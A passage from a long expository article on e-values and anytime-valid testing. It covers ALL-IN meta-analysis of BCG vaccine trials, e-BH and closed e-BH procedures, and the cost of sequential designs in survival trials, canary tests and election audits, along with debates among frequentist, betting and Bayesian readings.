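4. They updated the product for every calendar day with a new case. New trials could join at any time, provided the committee admitted them before anyone in the discussion knew their results.

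The threshold was high because the committee had split a 5% error allowance. It assigned a tenth to infections and the rest to hospital admissions, then divided each share equally between benefit and harm. This left 0.25% for a benefit against infection, which gives a threshold of 1/0.0025, or 400, and 2.25% for a benefit against hospital admission, which gives a threshold of 1/0.0225, or about 44.

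Researchers can also use the product to work out how much evidence is still missing. If the first trial has reached 8, the later ones have to contribute a factor of 50 to bring the product to 400. Each trial's team may choose its own effect size to bet on, perhaps one learned from earlier trials, as long as it does so before seeing the data it bets on.

Multiplying the trials' betting scores tests the hypothesis that the vaccine has no effect in any of the trials, so one very successful trial can be enough to reject it. But when trials have opposite effects, losses in some reduce the winnings from others. The committee suspected that BCG might work differently in elderly people, so it planned a separate meta-analysis for them before seeing any data. When researchers have no idea which trials should show an effect, ter Schure and Grünwald recommend dividing the money among the trials, which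 means averaging the scores.

By the end of 2020, before any of the trials had finished, the collaboration had concluded that BCG brought healthcare workers no clinically relevant benefit. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this conclusion required only interim data from two trials, one in South Africa, which had an unforeseen winter wave, and one in the Netherlands, where infections surged after the summer. The 2022 analysis of seven trials puts the hazard ratio at 0.98, with an anytime-valid 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.27. An ordinary 95% interval from the same data would run from about 0.83 to 1.16. The wider interval includes 0.8, so taken alone it doesn't quite rule out the smallest benefit the committee cared about.

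A later conventional meta-analysis of nine trials, *The Impact of Bacillus Calmette-Guérin (BCG) Revaccination on COVID-19 Infection*, also finds no sign of protection. The odds ratio for symptomatic Covid-19 was 1.05, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.17. The paper calls this "definitive proof" of no effect, which is too strong, since a reduction of a few percent would fit the data.

### Trials that exist because of earlier trials

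Researchers usually decide whether to run a new trial after looking at the old ones. This is sensible, but it affects which meta-analyses get done. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers run a second trial of the same size only if the first shows a significant benefit at the one-sided 2.5% level. The second trial is unbiased, but every meta-analysis of the two trials includes a first trial that was significant by chance. An ordinary meta-analysis will therefore be falsely significant about 34% of the time.

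In 2019 ter Schure and Grünwald named this accumulation bias. Ter Schure and colleagues stress that it can also make a treatment look worse than it is. Researchers may not run a third trial if the first two agree, but are more likely to run one if they conflict. A meta-analysis of three trials is then likely to contain a disappointing trial even when the treatment works. Bias in either direction can arise without anyone hiding data, and the analyst rarely knows what rule other researchers used to decide whether to run another trial.

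ALL-IN meta-analysis doesn't need that rule, because the product is an e-value whether or not the first result prompted the second trial. By Ville's inequality, at most 1 in 40 treatments that do nothing will ever bring the product to 40. Five of the seven BCG trials stopped recruiting early, and the interval is valid whether or not the disappointing results played a part, which is impossible to know.

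That guarantee applies across all the treatments that researchers start to test, including those they drop after one trial. It does not hold separately for the treatments that get a second trial. If researchers run a second trial only after a first e-value of 20, the second trial only has to double the money to reach 40, and for a useless treatment the chance of that can be as high as 1/2. The method also does not correct the estimate. It uses an interval of about three standard errors on each side instead of two, but the estimate in the middle can still be too high because of how the trials came about.

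The extra width is unnecessary when earlier results did not influence which trials took place. After the mpox emergency of 2022, researchers launched five trials of the drug tecovirimat under a common protocol, and no trial's launch depended on another's results. The outbreak then ended, and further trials became unlikely. Ter Schure and colleagues recommend ordinary intervals for a case like this.

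### Testing many hypotheses at once

A study may also test many hypotheses, for example whether each of several thousand genes is linked to a disease. Some true null hypotheses will look false by luck. The false discovery proportion is the share of rejected null hypotheses that are true, counted as 0 if the researcher rejects none. Its expected value is the false discovery rate. Since 1995 researchers have mostly controlled this rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, which works on p-values. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduces a counterpart for e-values called e-BH.

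With K hypotheses and a permitted rate of α, e-BH looks for the largest k such that the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα), and rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. With 10 hypotheses and a rate of 10%, the k-th largest must reach 100/k:

| Rank k | Required | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 |

The other six e-values are at most 8, below the lowest threshold, which is 10 for the tenth-largest e-value, so e-BH makes three discoveries. If the top three e-values had each been 40, e-BH would still have rejected all three hypotheses, although none of the e-values would have reached 100.

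The proof that e-BH works takes two steps, which *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) sets out. Suppose the procedure rejects k hypotheses. Every rejected hypothesis has an e-value e of at least K/(kα), which is the same as saying that 1/k is at most αe/K. Each wrong rejection adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, so

false discovery proportion ≤ (α/K) × (sum of the e-values of the true null hypotheses).

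Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected value of the right-hand side is at most α. The proof only uses sums of expected values, so the e-values can depend on one another in any way.

BH rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values if the k-th smallest is at most kα/K. This is e-BH with 1/p in place of the e-values, but the e-BH proof does not apply because 1/p is not an e-value. BH therefore needs an assumption about how the p-values are related. It is enough that the p-values of the true null hypotheses are independent of each other and of the rest, or that the p-values satisfy a form of positive dependence called PRDS. The Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) procedure allows unknown dependence by dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 2.9 for 10 hypotheses and 9.4 for 7,000.

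Ramdas and colleagues note that the researcher may reject any set of S hypotheses whose e-values all exceed K/(Sα), not only the largest such set. The proof above also covers this choice. They add that she can apply e-BH to several e-processes at a time she chooses based on the data, even if earlier results determined which treatment she tried next.

### The weakness of e-BH and its successors

e-BH is usually criticized for making too few discoveries. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) observes that its actual false discovery rate is often far below the permitted one, which reduces power and discourages people from using it. The proof shows why: its bound on the false discovery rate counts the whole e-value of each true null hypothesis, even when that e-value is too small for rejection and so cannot cause a false discovery.

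Researchers who only have p-values gain little by converting them to e-values and running e-BH. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) compares this approach, using the second calibrator in the table above, with BY. BY should reject more hypotheses when (ln p)² exceeds ln K + 0.577, where p is the p-value at the rejection threshold. With K = 1,000 hypotheses, this holds for every p-value below about 0.065, so BY will nearly always be the better choice.

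For genuine e-values there is now a uniform improvement. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, start from the observation that the task would be easy if the researcher knew which null hypotheses were true. She could average their e-values, call the result A, and reject any set whose false discovery proportion is at most αA. The expected value of αA is at most α. She doesn't know the true ones, so she requires the same inequality for every group of hypotheses that might be the true ones. A set R of rejections passes if, for every group G,

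average e-value in G ≥ (share of R that lies in G)/α.

This is closed e-BH. Suppose there are two hypotheses with e-values of 15 and 5, and α is 10%. E-BH requires 20 for the larger or 10 for the smaller, so it rejects neither. Closed e-BH rejects both:

| Hypotheses that might be true | Average e-value | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 15 | 5 |
| Only the second | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

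The second hypothesis is rejected with an e-value of only 5, which would not be enough if it were tested alone at the 10% level. It is enough here because one false rejection out of two makes the false discovery proportion 1/2 rather than 1.

An e-value too small to reject its own hypothesis can still help reject another. In the example with ten hypotheses, closed e-BH also rejects the fourth, whose e-value is 8, if the other six e-values are 2 each. The critical group consists of the fourth hypothesis and those six, and its average e-value is 2.9, above the required 2.5. If the other six e-values are 0, the average is 1.1 and the fourth hypothesis is not rejected.

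Closed e-BH never rejects fewer hypotheses than e-BH. Xu and colleagues compared the two on monthly returns of 426 cryptocurrencies from 2015 to 2021, with e-values that came from three investment strategies:

| Strategy | e-BH at 5% | Closed e-BH at 5% | e-BH at 20% | Closed e-BH at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 3 | 9 | 18 | 68 |
| Rebalance 30% | 21 | 34 | 55 | 124 |
| Rebalance 50% | 42 | 62 | 83 | 140 |

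These gains are large but depend on the data. The two procedures gave almost identical results in the experiments in *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, which runs one data set through many defensible analyses.

The same idea improves procedures for p-values. Xu and colleagues built a closed version of BY, and Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, solved the harder problem of BH itself. The user supplies only p-values, and the e-values appear inside the method. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the numbers of discoveries on four standard data sets were:

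| Hypotheses | BY | Closed BY | BH | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 767 | 801 |
| 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 | 1,412 |
| 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 | 1,275 |

Closing the procedures adds between 2% and 10% more rejections on the three large data sets, or 12% for BY on the one with 4,289 hypotheses. Switching from closed BY to BH adds far more, but BH and closed BH rely on positive dependence or a somewhat weaker condition. A guarantee for every kind of dependence still greatly reduces the number of rejections when the data come as p-values.

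Other e-value procedures may make more discoveries than closed e-BH on particular data. *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (2026) proves that many procedures of the closed type are admissible at the error rates people use, so no other procedure based on e-values with unknown dependence can do at least as well in every case and better in some. One can choose among them according to the effects one expects. In one simulated setting with independent data, *Optimal Certified Multiple Testing with E-values* (2026) reports power of 14.6% for e-BH, about 26% for two stronger variants and 29.4% for its own procedure. The new procedure's advantage over one of those variants was at most 3.4 percentage points and nearly vanished for very weak and very strong effects.

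Closed e-BH also allows several sets of rejections to pass the test at once. The bound on the false discovery proportion holds for all of them together, so the researcher may pick one after seeing the data. A biologist who can run only a few follow-up experiments can report a smaller set, provided that it passes too. With e-values of 15 and 5, for example, the researcher may reject both hypotheses or only the first, but not only the second. She may also choose α after seeing the data, because the e-values don't depend on it. The false discovery proportion divided by the α she chose then has an expected value of at most 1.

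## What the method costs and where it is used

A researcher who wants to be free to stop or extend a study at any time has to plan for more data than an ordinary test needs. In a preliminary experiment, Grünwald and colleagues found that their e-value tests needed less data than standard Bayes factor tests but a bit more than ordinary ones. The difference depends mainly on how often the researcher looks at the data and whether there is an effect.

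### The price in a survival trial

The logrank test compares how quickly deaths or other events occur in two groups of patients. *The Safe Logrank Test* (Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) turns it into a series of bets on which group the next event will come from. If the treatment does nothing, every patient still at risk is equally likely to be next, so with 500 patients at risk in each group, the probability that the next event is in the treatment group is 1/2. If the hazard ratio is 0.7, each treated patient faces 70% of an untreated patient's risk, and the probability falls to 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. Someone who bets on this alternative multiplies her capital by 0.82 for an event in the treatment group and by 1.18 for one in the control group. She recalculates the probabilities whenever the numbers at risk change.

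Suppose a trial uses a one-sided 5% test and should have an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis if the hazard ratio is 0.7. Ter Schure and colleagues give 195 events as the size of an ordinary trial with one analysis at the end. A normal approximation gives the other figures in this table:

| Design | Chance of rejecting | Most events needed | Average events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, one analysis | 80% | 195 | 195 |
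| O'Brien–Fleming, checked after every event | 80% | 210 | 150 |
| E-value test, checked after every event | 80% | 280 | 165 |
| E-value test, checked only at the end | 80% | 370 | 370 |
| E-value test with no maximum | 100% | No limit | 197 |

The O'Brien–Fleming design is a standard way of monitoring a trial. It requires very strong evidence early on and less as the trial approaches a maximum size fixed in advance.

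The e-value test may need up to about 44% more events than the ordinary test, but on average it uses about 15% fewer because it often stops early. A researcher who looks at the data only at the end needs almost twice as many events as with the ordinary test.

Ter Schure and colleagues simulated trials with hazard ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. The e-value test always needed a larger maximum number of events than the ordinary test. On average, it needed about as many events as the ordinary test or noticeably fewer when the hazard ratio was about 0.3 or more, where the ordinary test's normal approximation is reasonable. It needed more events than the O'Brien–Fleming test at every hazard ratio.

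If there is no maximum number of events and the true hazard ratio is 0.7, the e-value test eventually rejects the null hypothesis. On average it needs about as many events as the ordinary trial, which misses the effect one time in five.

These averages assume that the treatment works. If it has no effect, nearly every e-value trial with a maximum of 280 events will run to that maximum, compared with 195 events for the ordinary trial, unless the investigators stop it for futility. They can do so at any time without raising the false positive rate, but this reduces power because they will sometimes abandon a treatment that works.

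### A test on 20,000 past trials

Many real trials study treatments with little or no effect, so the average saving across medicine could be much smaller than in the table. Long and van Zwet examined this using more than 20,000 randomised trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They didn't have individual patient records, so they generated synthetic ones that matched each trial's published estimate and standard error at its original size, then extended them to up to five times that size. For each trial, they inferred the smallest clinically important effect from the planned sample size and bet on that effect.

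About 30% of the original trials had reached significance with an ordinary p-value. Matching that share with e-values required a planned sample size about 1.8 times the original, although the trials used about 1.5 times the original on average. If the 70% that never reached significance all ran to 1.8 times their original size, the successful trials must have stopped at about 0.8 times their original size on average. So early stopping saved data in the successful trials, but the unsuccessful ones needed more extra data than this saved. Long and van Zwet estimate that 44% of the trials belong to a narrow cluster of effects around zero.

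The factor of 1.5 is therefore a better guide for someone who funds many uncertain trials, while the logrank figures suit a researcher with good reason to expect an effect.

### Group-sequential designs

Group-sequential designs, such as Pocock's, also allow early stopping, but only at planned looks and with a planned maximum. In the example above, ter Schure and colleagues give a maximum of 205 events for O'Brien–Fleming with ten looks and 245 for Pocock's design. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look, and Pocock later decided it was unsuitable. Trial monitoring committees usually don't want to stop very early for benefit. A newer version, alpha-spending, lets the timing of the looks vary but still requires a maximum.

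The next table shows how far apart the two groups must be, in standard errors, before each test rejects:

| Events so far | O'Brien–Fleming, maximum 210 | E-value test for a hazard ratio of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.02 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 2.84 | 2.57 |
| 150 | 2.32 | 2.46 |
| 200 | 2.01 | 2.45 |
| 280 | Trial has ended | 2.50 |

The e-value test is easier to pass than the O'Brien–Fleming test early in a trial and harder to pass late. O'Brien–Fleming can set a final threshold close to 2 because it has used up its whole error allowance by then. If the result falls just short, the researchers have no allowance left for testing more data. The e-value test never uses up its allowance, so they can follow the patients for longer or start another trial.

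Ter Schure and colleagues also point out that alpha-spending relies on approximations that work poorly when the groups differ in size. The exact e-value test calculates its betting odds from the actual numbers at risk, so it keeps its guarantee with unequal groups and with very few events. Their own normal approximation to the e-value test does not keep the guarantee under those conditions, and they recommend it only for groups of equal size and hazard ratios between 0.5 and 2.

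Adaptive designs also allow unplanned changes, as e-values do. Statisticians have used these designs for more than 30 years to change a trial's size or select treatments partway through. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* shows that they are formally equivalent to e-value tests.

Researchers running the ordinary trial with 195 events might find after 100 events that the groups differ by 1.5 standard errors. If the treatment does nothing, the probability that the completed trial will reject is then about 20.7%. The researchers may replace the rest of the trial with any new test at the 20.7% level. If the hazard ratio is 0.7, collecting 200 more events instead of the planned 95 raises their chance of rejecting from about 82% to 96%. In betting terms, they have 0.207/0.05, or about 4.1, times their starting capital and stake all of it on the final test. They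 end with 20 times their starting capital if the test rejects and nothing if it doesn't.

They must make this change before the original trial ends, because by then the probability of rejecting is either 1 or 0. Researchers therefore have to choose between using the whole error allowance in one trial and keeping some for later. If nobody will extend the trial and the test statistic has a known null distribution, they can often improve an e-value test by converting it into an adaptive design that uses the full 5%.

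The same paper gives another reason to prefer e-values in some trials. Suppose two drugs for the same disease work about equally well, but one turns out to have more side effects. Researchers would naturally demand stronger evidence of benefit from that drug. E-values keep a form of error guarantee when researchers set the threshold for evidence after seeing such data, whereas an adaptive design requires them to fix it beforehand.

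### Software releases

Technology companies run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product. Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, writes that most of these tests now serve as safety checks on new software rather than comparisons of button colours or headlines. In a canary test, a company first installs an update on a small random subset of devices and compares their performance with a control group's. If the update worsens performance, the company withdraws it before it reaches everyone.

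Group-sequential methods suit this task badly, because data arrive continuously and every minute of waiting exposes users to the fault. With e-values, engineers can test after each new observation. If equal numbers of devices run the old and new versions, and the update raises the crash rate by 50%, then 60% of crashes come from the new version instead of 50%. As with the earlier coin that lands heads 60% of the time, someone who bets on exactly this change reaches an e-value of 20 after about 149 crashes.

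A canary test may track hundreds of measurements at once. With 200 of them and a false discovery rate of 5%, e-BH requires an e-value of 4,000 to report a single fault. That threshold is 200 times higher, but the bettor reaches it after about 412 crashes, less than three times as many, because her capital grows exponentially. (This assumes that past crashes don't help predict which group the next one comes from. One broken device that keeps crashing would violate the assumption.)

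Leiden University (2025) reports that Netflix already uses e-values in practice. Grünwald, who works at the Dutch research institute CWI, says in CWI's *revolutionizing statistics to tame the replication crisis* that he is sure of this and knows that Amazon is working on it. Lindon explains why the method suits canary tests but doesn't report how quickly it catches faults or how often it raises false alarms, so the benefit to users is hard to judge.

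### Clinical trials

In medicine, the betting version of the logrank test has been used in at least one real application, the BCG meta-analysis described earlier. The comparisons with O'Brien–Fleming are simulations, and the e-values for the Pfizer/BioNTech and CureVac vaccines came from reanalysing published results.

Other proposals are still at the design stage. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) presents e-values as a practical option for trials with repeated looks at the data and changes that depend on it. At the usual one-sided 2.5% level, the capital has to reach 40. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* covers small trials in which every patient gets the treatment and either responds or doesn't, a common format in early cancer research. Its bets maximise power or minimise the expected number of patients,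 optionally with a lower limit on power. The paper describes these designs as a viable alternative to the best existing ones.

The sequence of bets in a survival trial may also become unfair, because patients usually join over months or years while the trial measures each patient's survival from the day they joined. New information about the risks soon after joining can therefore arrive after the bettor has already bet on later risks. This problem doesn't arise when everyone's risk follows the calendar, as with infections during a pandemic.

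### Election audits

A risk-limiting audit checks a reported election result against the paper ballots. The null hypothesis is that the reported winner did not win. Officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they can reject this hypothesis, and if they never can, they count every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 10%, an audit of a wrong result has at most a 10% chance of ending without a full count. An audit must reach a decision, so officials need a test that lets them keep sampling.

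BRAVO, an election-audit method that Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, uses Wald's likelihood ratio. Suppose the reported winner of a two-candidate race received 55% of the vote in the reported count. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the capital by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each one for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The audit stops when the capital reaches 10. If the reported share is right, this takes about 470 ballots on average, but officials who want a 90% chance of finishing must be ready to examine roughly 1,000. An ordinary test at the same level with 90% power would need about 650.

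Close races require many more ballots, about 11,600 on average when the winner has 51% of the vote. Officials can examine far fewer if the voting machines keep a record of each ballot that can be compared with the paper. With a two-point margin, the winner has two extra votes per 100 ballots, and one wrong record can shift the margin by at most two votes. If the reported winner really lost or tied, at least one record in 100 must therefore be wrong. A bet that multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 when a ballot matches its record, and loses it all otherwise, reaches 10 times the starting stake after 230 matches in a row. Practical versions hold back some money so that one error doesn't ruin the audit, which raises the number of matches needed to about 240.

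Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits in November 2017, mostly by comparing ballots with their records. The audits confirmed the reported winners. Published tests of the newer betting strategies for sampling without replacement (see the discussion of estimation) used simulations.

### What limits adoption

Choosing the alternative is harder than choosing a significance level, and a poor choice can waste data. In the survival trial, a bet on a hazard ratio of 0.7 still works well if the treatment is better than expected. If the true ratio is 0.5, it needs about 70 events on average, compared with 55 for a bet on 0.5. If the true ratio is 0.8, it needs about 770, compared with 490 for a bet on 0.8. At 0.85, the capital tends to shrink even though the treatment works. The same can happen in an audit. If the reported share was 60% but the true share is 52%, BRAVO will probably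 lead to a full hand count even though the right candidate won. The bettor can instead learn the alternative from the data, but learning it also uses up some data.

Long and van Zwet found the same trade-off in the Cochrane trials. Betting on large effects detects them quickly but wastes much of the sample when effects are small. A bet on small effects reaches high power only at sample sizes that are too large for most trials. Betting on the smallest clinically important effect worked well in their collection. Funders have to budget for the maximum sample size as well as the average, so an e-value trial often turns out to be less expensive than it looked on the grant application.

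Software is a more practical obstacle. Ter Schure and colleagues provide their test in an R package, but standard statistical programs have p-values built in. Tyron Lardy, who wrote his doctoral thesis on e-values, told Leiden University that the theory exists but "we still need good software to go with" the formulas. Grünwald adds in the CWI article that the best e-value is often difficult to calculate, though other groups have developed versions that are easy to compute but not optimal. Developers are still adding basic features, such as code for stopping trials that are unlikely to succeed, which Arias, Ly and colleagues (2026) link to in a separate development branch of the R package.

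Grünwald, Koolen and Johanna Ziegel, who support e-values, concede that e-value analyses may need more data than classical ones and that no single way of choosing the best e-value suits every task. They were writing as guest editors of the magazine issue that opens with Jordan's *From P-values to E-values*.

Many trial statisticians see no need to replace the p-value. In *Decision making versus inference. p-values are not the issue* (2025), a talk at the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), which runs cancer trials, Rufibach of the drug company Merck KGaA calls banning p-values "ridiculous" and wants better education in their use. According to EORTC's *P-Value Workshop* (2025), participants stressed that p-values remain relevant but warned against relying on them alone. Their main concern was how to weigh benefits against risks, a problem e-values don't solve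 either. Lardy also blames habit, saying that many people know the limitations of p-values but stick to what is familiar.

Regulators also have reasons for caution. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance defines an adaptive trial as one with modifications planned in advance. An e-value keeps its error guarantee when a company extends a trial without having planned to, but the guarantee doesn't cover other risks of unplanned changes, such as staff learning the interim results and treating patients differently. A company can reduce these risks by specifying the e-value, the threshold and the rules for access to interim data in the protocol, even if it leaves the stopping time open.

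## What a large win is evidence of

Suppose a drug trial ends with an e-value of 30 against the hypothesis that the drug does nothing. A regulator rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level because 30 is above 20, as she would have with 21 or 3,000. A scientist takes 30 as the strength of the evidence and uses no threshold. A statistician says the results were 30 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. If the e-value had been 0.1, the regulator would not reject, the scientist would see a lost bet, and the statistician might see evidence for the null hypothesis.

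These readings roughly match the three main traditions of testing, which go back to Neyman and Pearson, to Fisher, and to Jeffreys. Grünwald and colleagues conclude that e-values unify and correct ideas from all three.

### A limit on false positives

The regulator's reading is the safest because it relies only on theorems, Markov's and Ville's inequalities. But it gives little reason to use e-values when the sample size and significance level are fixed in advance, since an ordinary test offers the same guarantee with more power. It supports e-values mainly where the ordinary guarantee fails, such as when researchers extend a study without having planned to.

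The guarantee also applies to the procedure, not to the particular drug. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which only ten work, and eight of those ten reach an e-value of 20. Up to 5% of the 990 useless drugs, or about 50, may also reach it. As many as six in seven of the drugs that pass could then be useless, even though the guarantee holds.

### A measure of evidence

A single observation can't contradict most probability statements. A 40% chance of rain, for example, is compatible with both rain and a dry day. Cournot's principle connects probability to observation by letting us count an improbable event against a theory if someone named the event in advance. Vovk notes that Jacob Bernoulli discussed this connection before Cournot, who added the claim that it is the only one between probability and the world.

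Shafer treats Cournot's principle as a special case of betting. Someone who names an event with probability 1/30 and sees it happen could have turned 1 euro into 30 by betting on it. Shafer gives the same weight to an e-value of 30 from a graded bet, which also pays something on other outcomes.

Shafer credits a graded bet only with what it actually won, even though an all-or-nothing bet might have won more. If the graded bet pays 30, the event "this bet pays 30 or more" had probability at most 1/30 and often much less, so an all-or-nothing bet on that event would have paid at least 30. But the bettor couldn't have named the event beforehand, because she didn't know her bet would pay 30.

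This reading makes the evidence depend on the bettor. In the earlier normal example, an outcome of 30 gives the same p-value whichever positive mean the statistician chooses as the alternative, but the e-value is 1.3 if she bet on a mean of 1 and 55 if she bet on 20. An e-value therefore measures the evidence a particular bet produced, and another bettor might have obtained more from the same data. Vovk considers it an advantage of p-values that they don't depend on the alternative in problems like this one.

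A large win also counts against the forecast as a whole, including any assumptions behind it. In a drug trial, the forecast may fail because the drug works, because staff broke the randomisation, or because patients influenced one another. When discussants raised doubts about background assumptions, Shafer replied that these mainly concern how to make predictions, not how to test them. That distinction is fair, but it means that a win doesn't identify which assumption is wrong.

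The forecast's fault may also be too small to matter. Priyantha Wijayatunga, one of the discussants, cited a data set with 52,263,471 successes in 104,490,000 trials, a success rate of 50.018%. The p-value against a rate of exactly 50% is about 0.0003. The best bet in hindsight would have multiplied the stake by nearly 700, but a bettor who spread her money evenly over all possible rates would have ended with only 8% of her stake. Even if she had won, that would not show that a difference of 0.018 percentage points is important. Shafer proposes widening the forecast to an interval that reflects the precision we care about, such as 49.9% to 50.1%, and betting against that.

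### A generalised likelihood ratio

For a single null distribution, the statistician's reading is exactly right. Ramdas and colleagues extend it by describing test supermartingales and e-processes as generalisations of likelihood ratios, including for hypotheses too broad for anyone to write down a likelihood.

The reciprocal of an e-value need not be a valid e-value against the alternative, so an e-value of 0.1 is evidence for the null hypothesis only in special cases.

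To treat a likelihood ratio as an e-value, we also need to know that the alternative was not chosen to fit the data. Many advocates of likelihood compare hypotheses after seeing the data. After seven heads in eight tosses, they can say that the data are 12.6 times as probable for a coin with a 7/8 chance of heads as for a fair coin. This is true, but nobody chose that alternative beforehand. If experimenters with fair coins always picked the best-fitting alternative after eight tosses and claimed the ratio as winnings, they would report 4.2 on average, whereas an e-value can average at most 1 when the coin is fair.

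### Bets that are settled

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also based probability on betting, but in his theory people use betting odds to express the strength of their evidence about a question. If the question is whether a statistical hypothesis is true, the odds change as data arrive, and usually nobody learns the answer for certain. Shafer remarks that this becomes a theory about bets that are never settled. In game-theoretic statistics, Skeptic bets on something that will be observed, such as the next coin toss, and the result of her bet is new evidence about the probabilities.

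De Finetti required a person's odds to be coherent, which means that nobody can bet against them with a guaranteed profit. A forecaster who would pay 0.60 euros each for a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain is incoherent, because he would pay 1.20 euros for two tickets that together always pay 1. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain every day is coherent, but Skeptic can multiply her money by up to ten on each dry day, which shows that his forecasts are bad. Her winnings depend on what Reality does as well as on the odds Forecaster offers, whereas coherence depends only on the odds.

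The forecasts may still be someone's personal opinion. Shafer's point is that anyone who tests them is treating them as claims about the world.

The difference in purpose also affects how much the bettor's motives matter. De Finetti used bets to find out what people believe, so he had to assume that the stakes were too small for attitudes to risk to distort the odds. Another discussant, Arthur Paul Pedersen, pointed out that small stakes alone don't ensure this and asked whether the problem affects Shafer's method. Shafer thought that bringing utility into testing would "only muddy the waters". He has a good case, because Skeptic's winnings depend on her bet, the forecast and the outcome, not on whether she believed in the bet.

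### Bayes factors and prior odds

In Bayesian statistics, a Bayes factor updates the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data.

Suppose only 1% of drugs like the one on trial work, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A Bayes factor of 30 is strong evidence that the drug works, but it raises the odds only to 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%, so the drug probably still doesn't work.

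When the null hypothesis is a single distribution and a bettor spreads her money over several alternatives, her payoff per euro staked equals the Bayes factor of a Bayesian who uses those shares as prior probabilities for the alternatives. She can simply report that a bet of 1 euro returned 30. To get a probability that the drug works, she would have to add prior odds and take the alternative implied by her bet seriously as a hypothesis.

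The numbers generally differ for composite null hypotheses, because a Bayes factor may be favourable under some of the null distributions, as in the earlier one-toss example. Grünwald notes in the discussion of Shafer's paper that many popular Bayes factors fail the stricter condition for an e-value. Some e-values also aren't Bayes factors. If scientists multiply their winnings from a series of improvised experiments, there may be no joint distribution from which to compute a Bayes factor.

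Barbara Osimani, a philosopher of science, accepted that betting scores retain more of the information in the data than p-values do. But she didn't think this gave them an advantage over Bayesian methods, or that they were easier to communicate. Her example in *Betting for Noise* (2020) is a 2013 study that linked ovulation to women's voting preferences. If the true difference between the groups were 2 percentage points, noise could produce observed differences anywhere from −30 to +30. A Bayesian can use the prior knowledge that such effects are usually small to shrink a large estimate.

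Suppose the observed difference is 20 points, with a standard error of 10. A Bayesian whose prior for the effect is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2 points would shrink the estimate to about 0.8 points. A bettor with similar expectations might bet on an effect of 2 points. Her e-value would be only 1.5, so she too would see that the study provides almost no evidence. If she had bet on an effect of 20 points, her e-value would be 7.4. Prior knowledge can therefore enter through the choice of bet, but the e-value doesn't correct the estimate or give a probability for the hypothesis.

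Shafer replied that Bayes's theorem gives probabilities for hypotheses while betting tests predictions, so the methods do not compete. Osimani is right that e-values offer little to someone who trusts her prior and wants to know how probable the hypothesis is. They are more useful to people who don't share a prior. Ramdas and colleagues note that planned peeking doesn't affect Bayesian inference when the prior reflects what the statistician believed before seeing any data, but problems arise when researchers test composite hypotheses with default priors chosen for convenience. An e-value's error guarantee holds under every null distribution, whether or not anyone believes the weights behind the bet.

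### Choosing the significance level afterwards

A researcher who planned a 5% test and gets a p-value of 0.001 isn't entitled to say that she rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.1% level, because she chose that level after seeing the data. If she chose the level this way in every study, she could reject every true null hypothesis at some level.

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows how this can lead to bad decisions. A health authority can leave things as they are, vaccinate everyone over 60, vaccinate everyone over 40, or vaccinate the whole population. If the vaccine is useless, these actions cost 0, 20, 100 and 500 units. The authority wants its expected cost in that case to be at most 1. It takes the most drastic action for which the p-value times the cost is at most 1:

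| P-value | Action | Probability if the vaccine is useless | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | None | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | Vaccinate over-60s | 4% | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.002 to 0.01 | Vaccinate over-40s | 0.8% | 100 | 0.8 |
| 0.002 or less | Vaccinate everyone | 0.2% | 500 | 1.0 |

The expected loss is 2.6, well above the limit, and adding more actions can increase it without bound. A choice between two actions can be just as risky if the data influence which two are available. In another of Grünwald's examples, officials propose more drastic programmes when the p-value is lower, and the expected loss is 3.

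With an e-value, the authority takes the most drastic action whose cost, if the vaccine is useless, does not exceed the e-value. In that case the e-value's expected value is at most 1, so the expected cost is also at most 1, however many actions there are and whoever chooses them. This bound holds even if circumstances change years later. For example, a company might find an old study of a drug that has since become cheap to produce, and use the study's e-value with a cost limit that nobody had considered at the time.

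The e-value still has to come from a suitable bet. An all-or-nothing bet at the 5% level pays at most 20 times the stake, so it would not justify vaccinating everyone over 40, however extreme the data.

The researcher may reject at any significance level α, even one chosen after seeing the data, provided the e-value is at least 1/α. If a false rejection at level α is scored as 1/α and any other outcome as 0, the expected score is at most 1.

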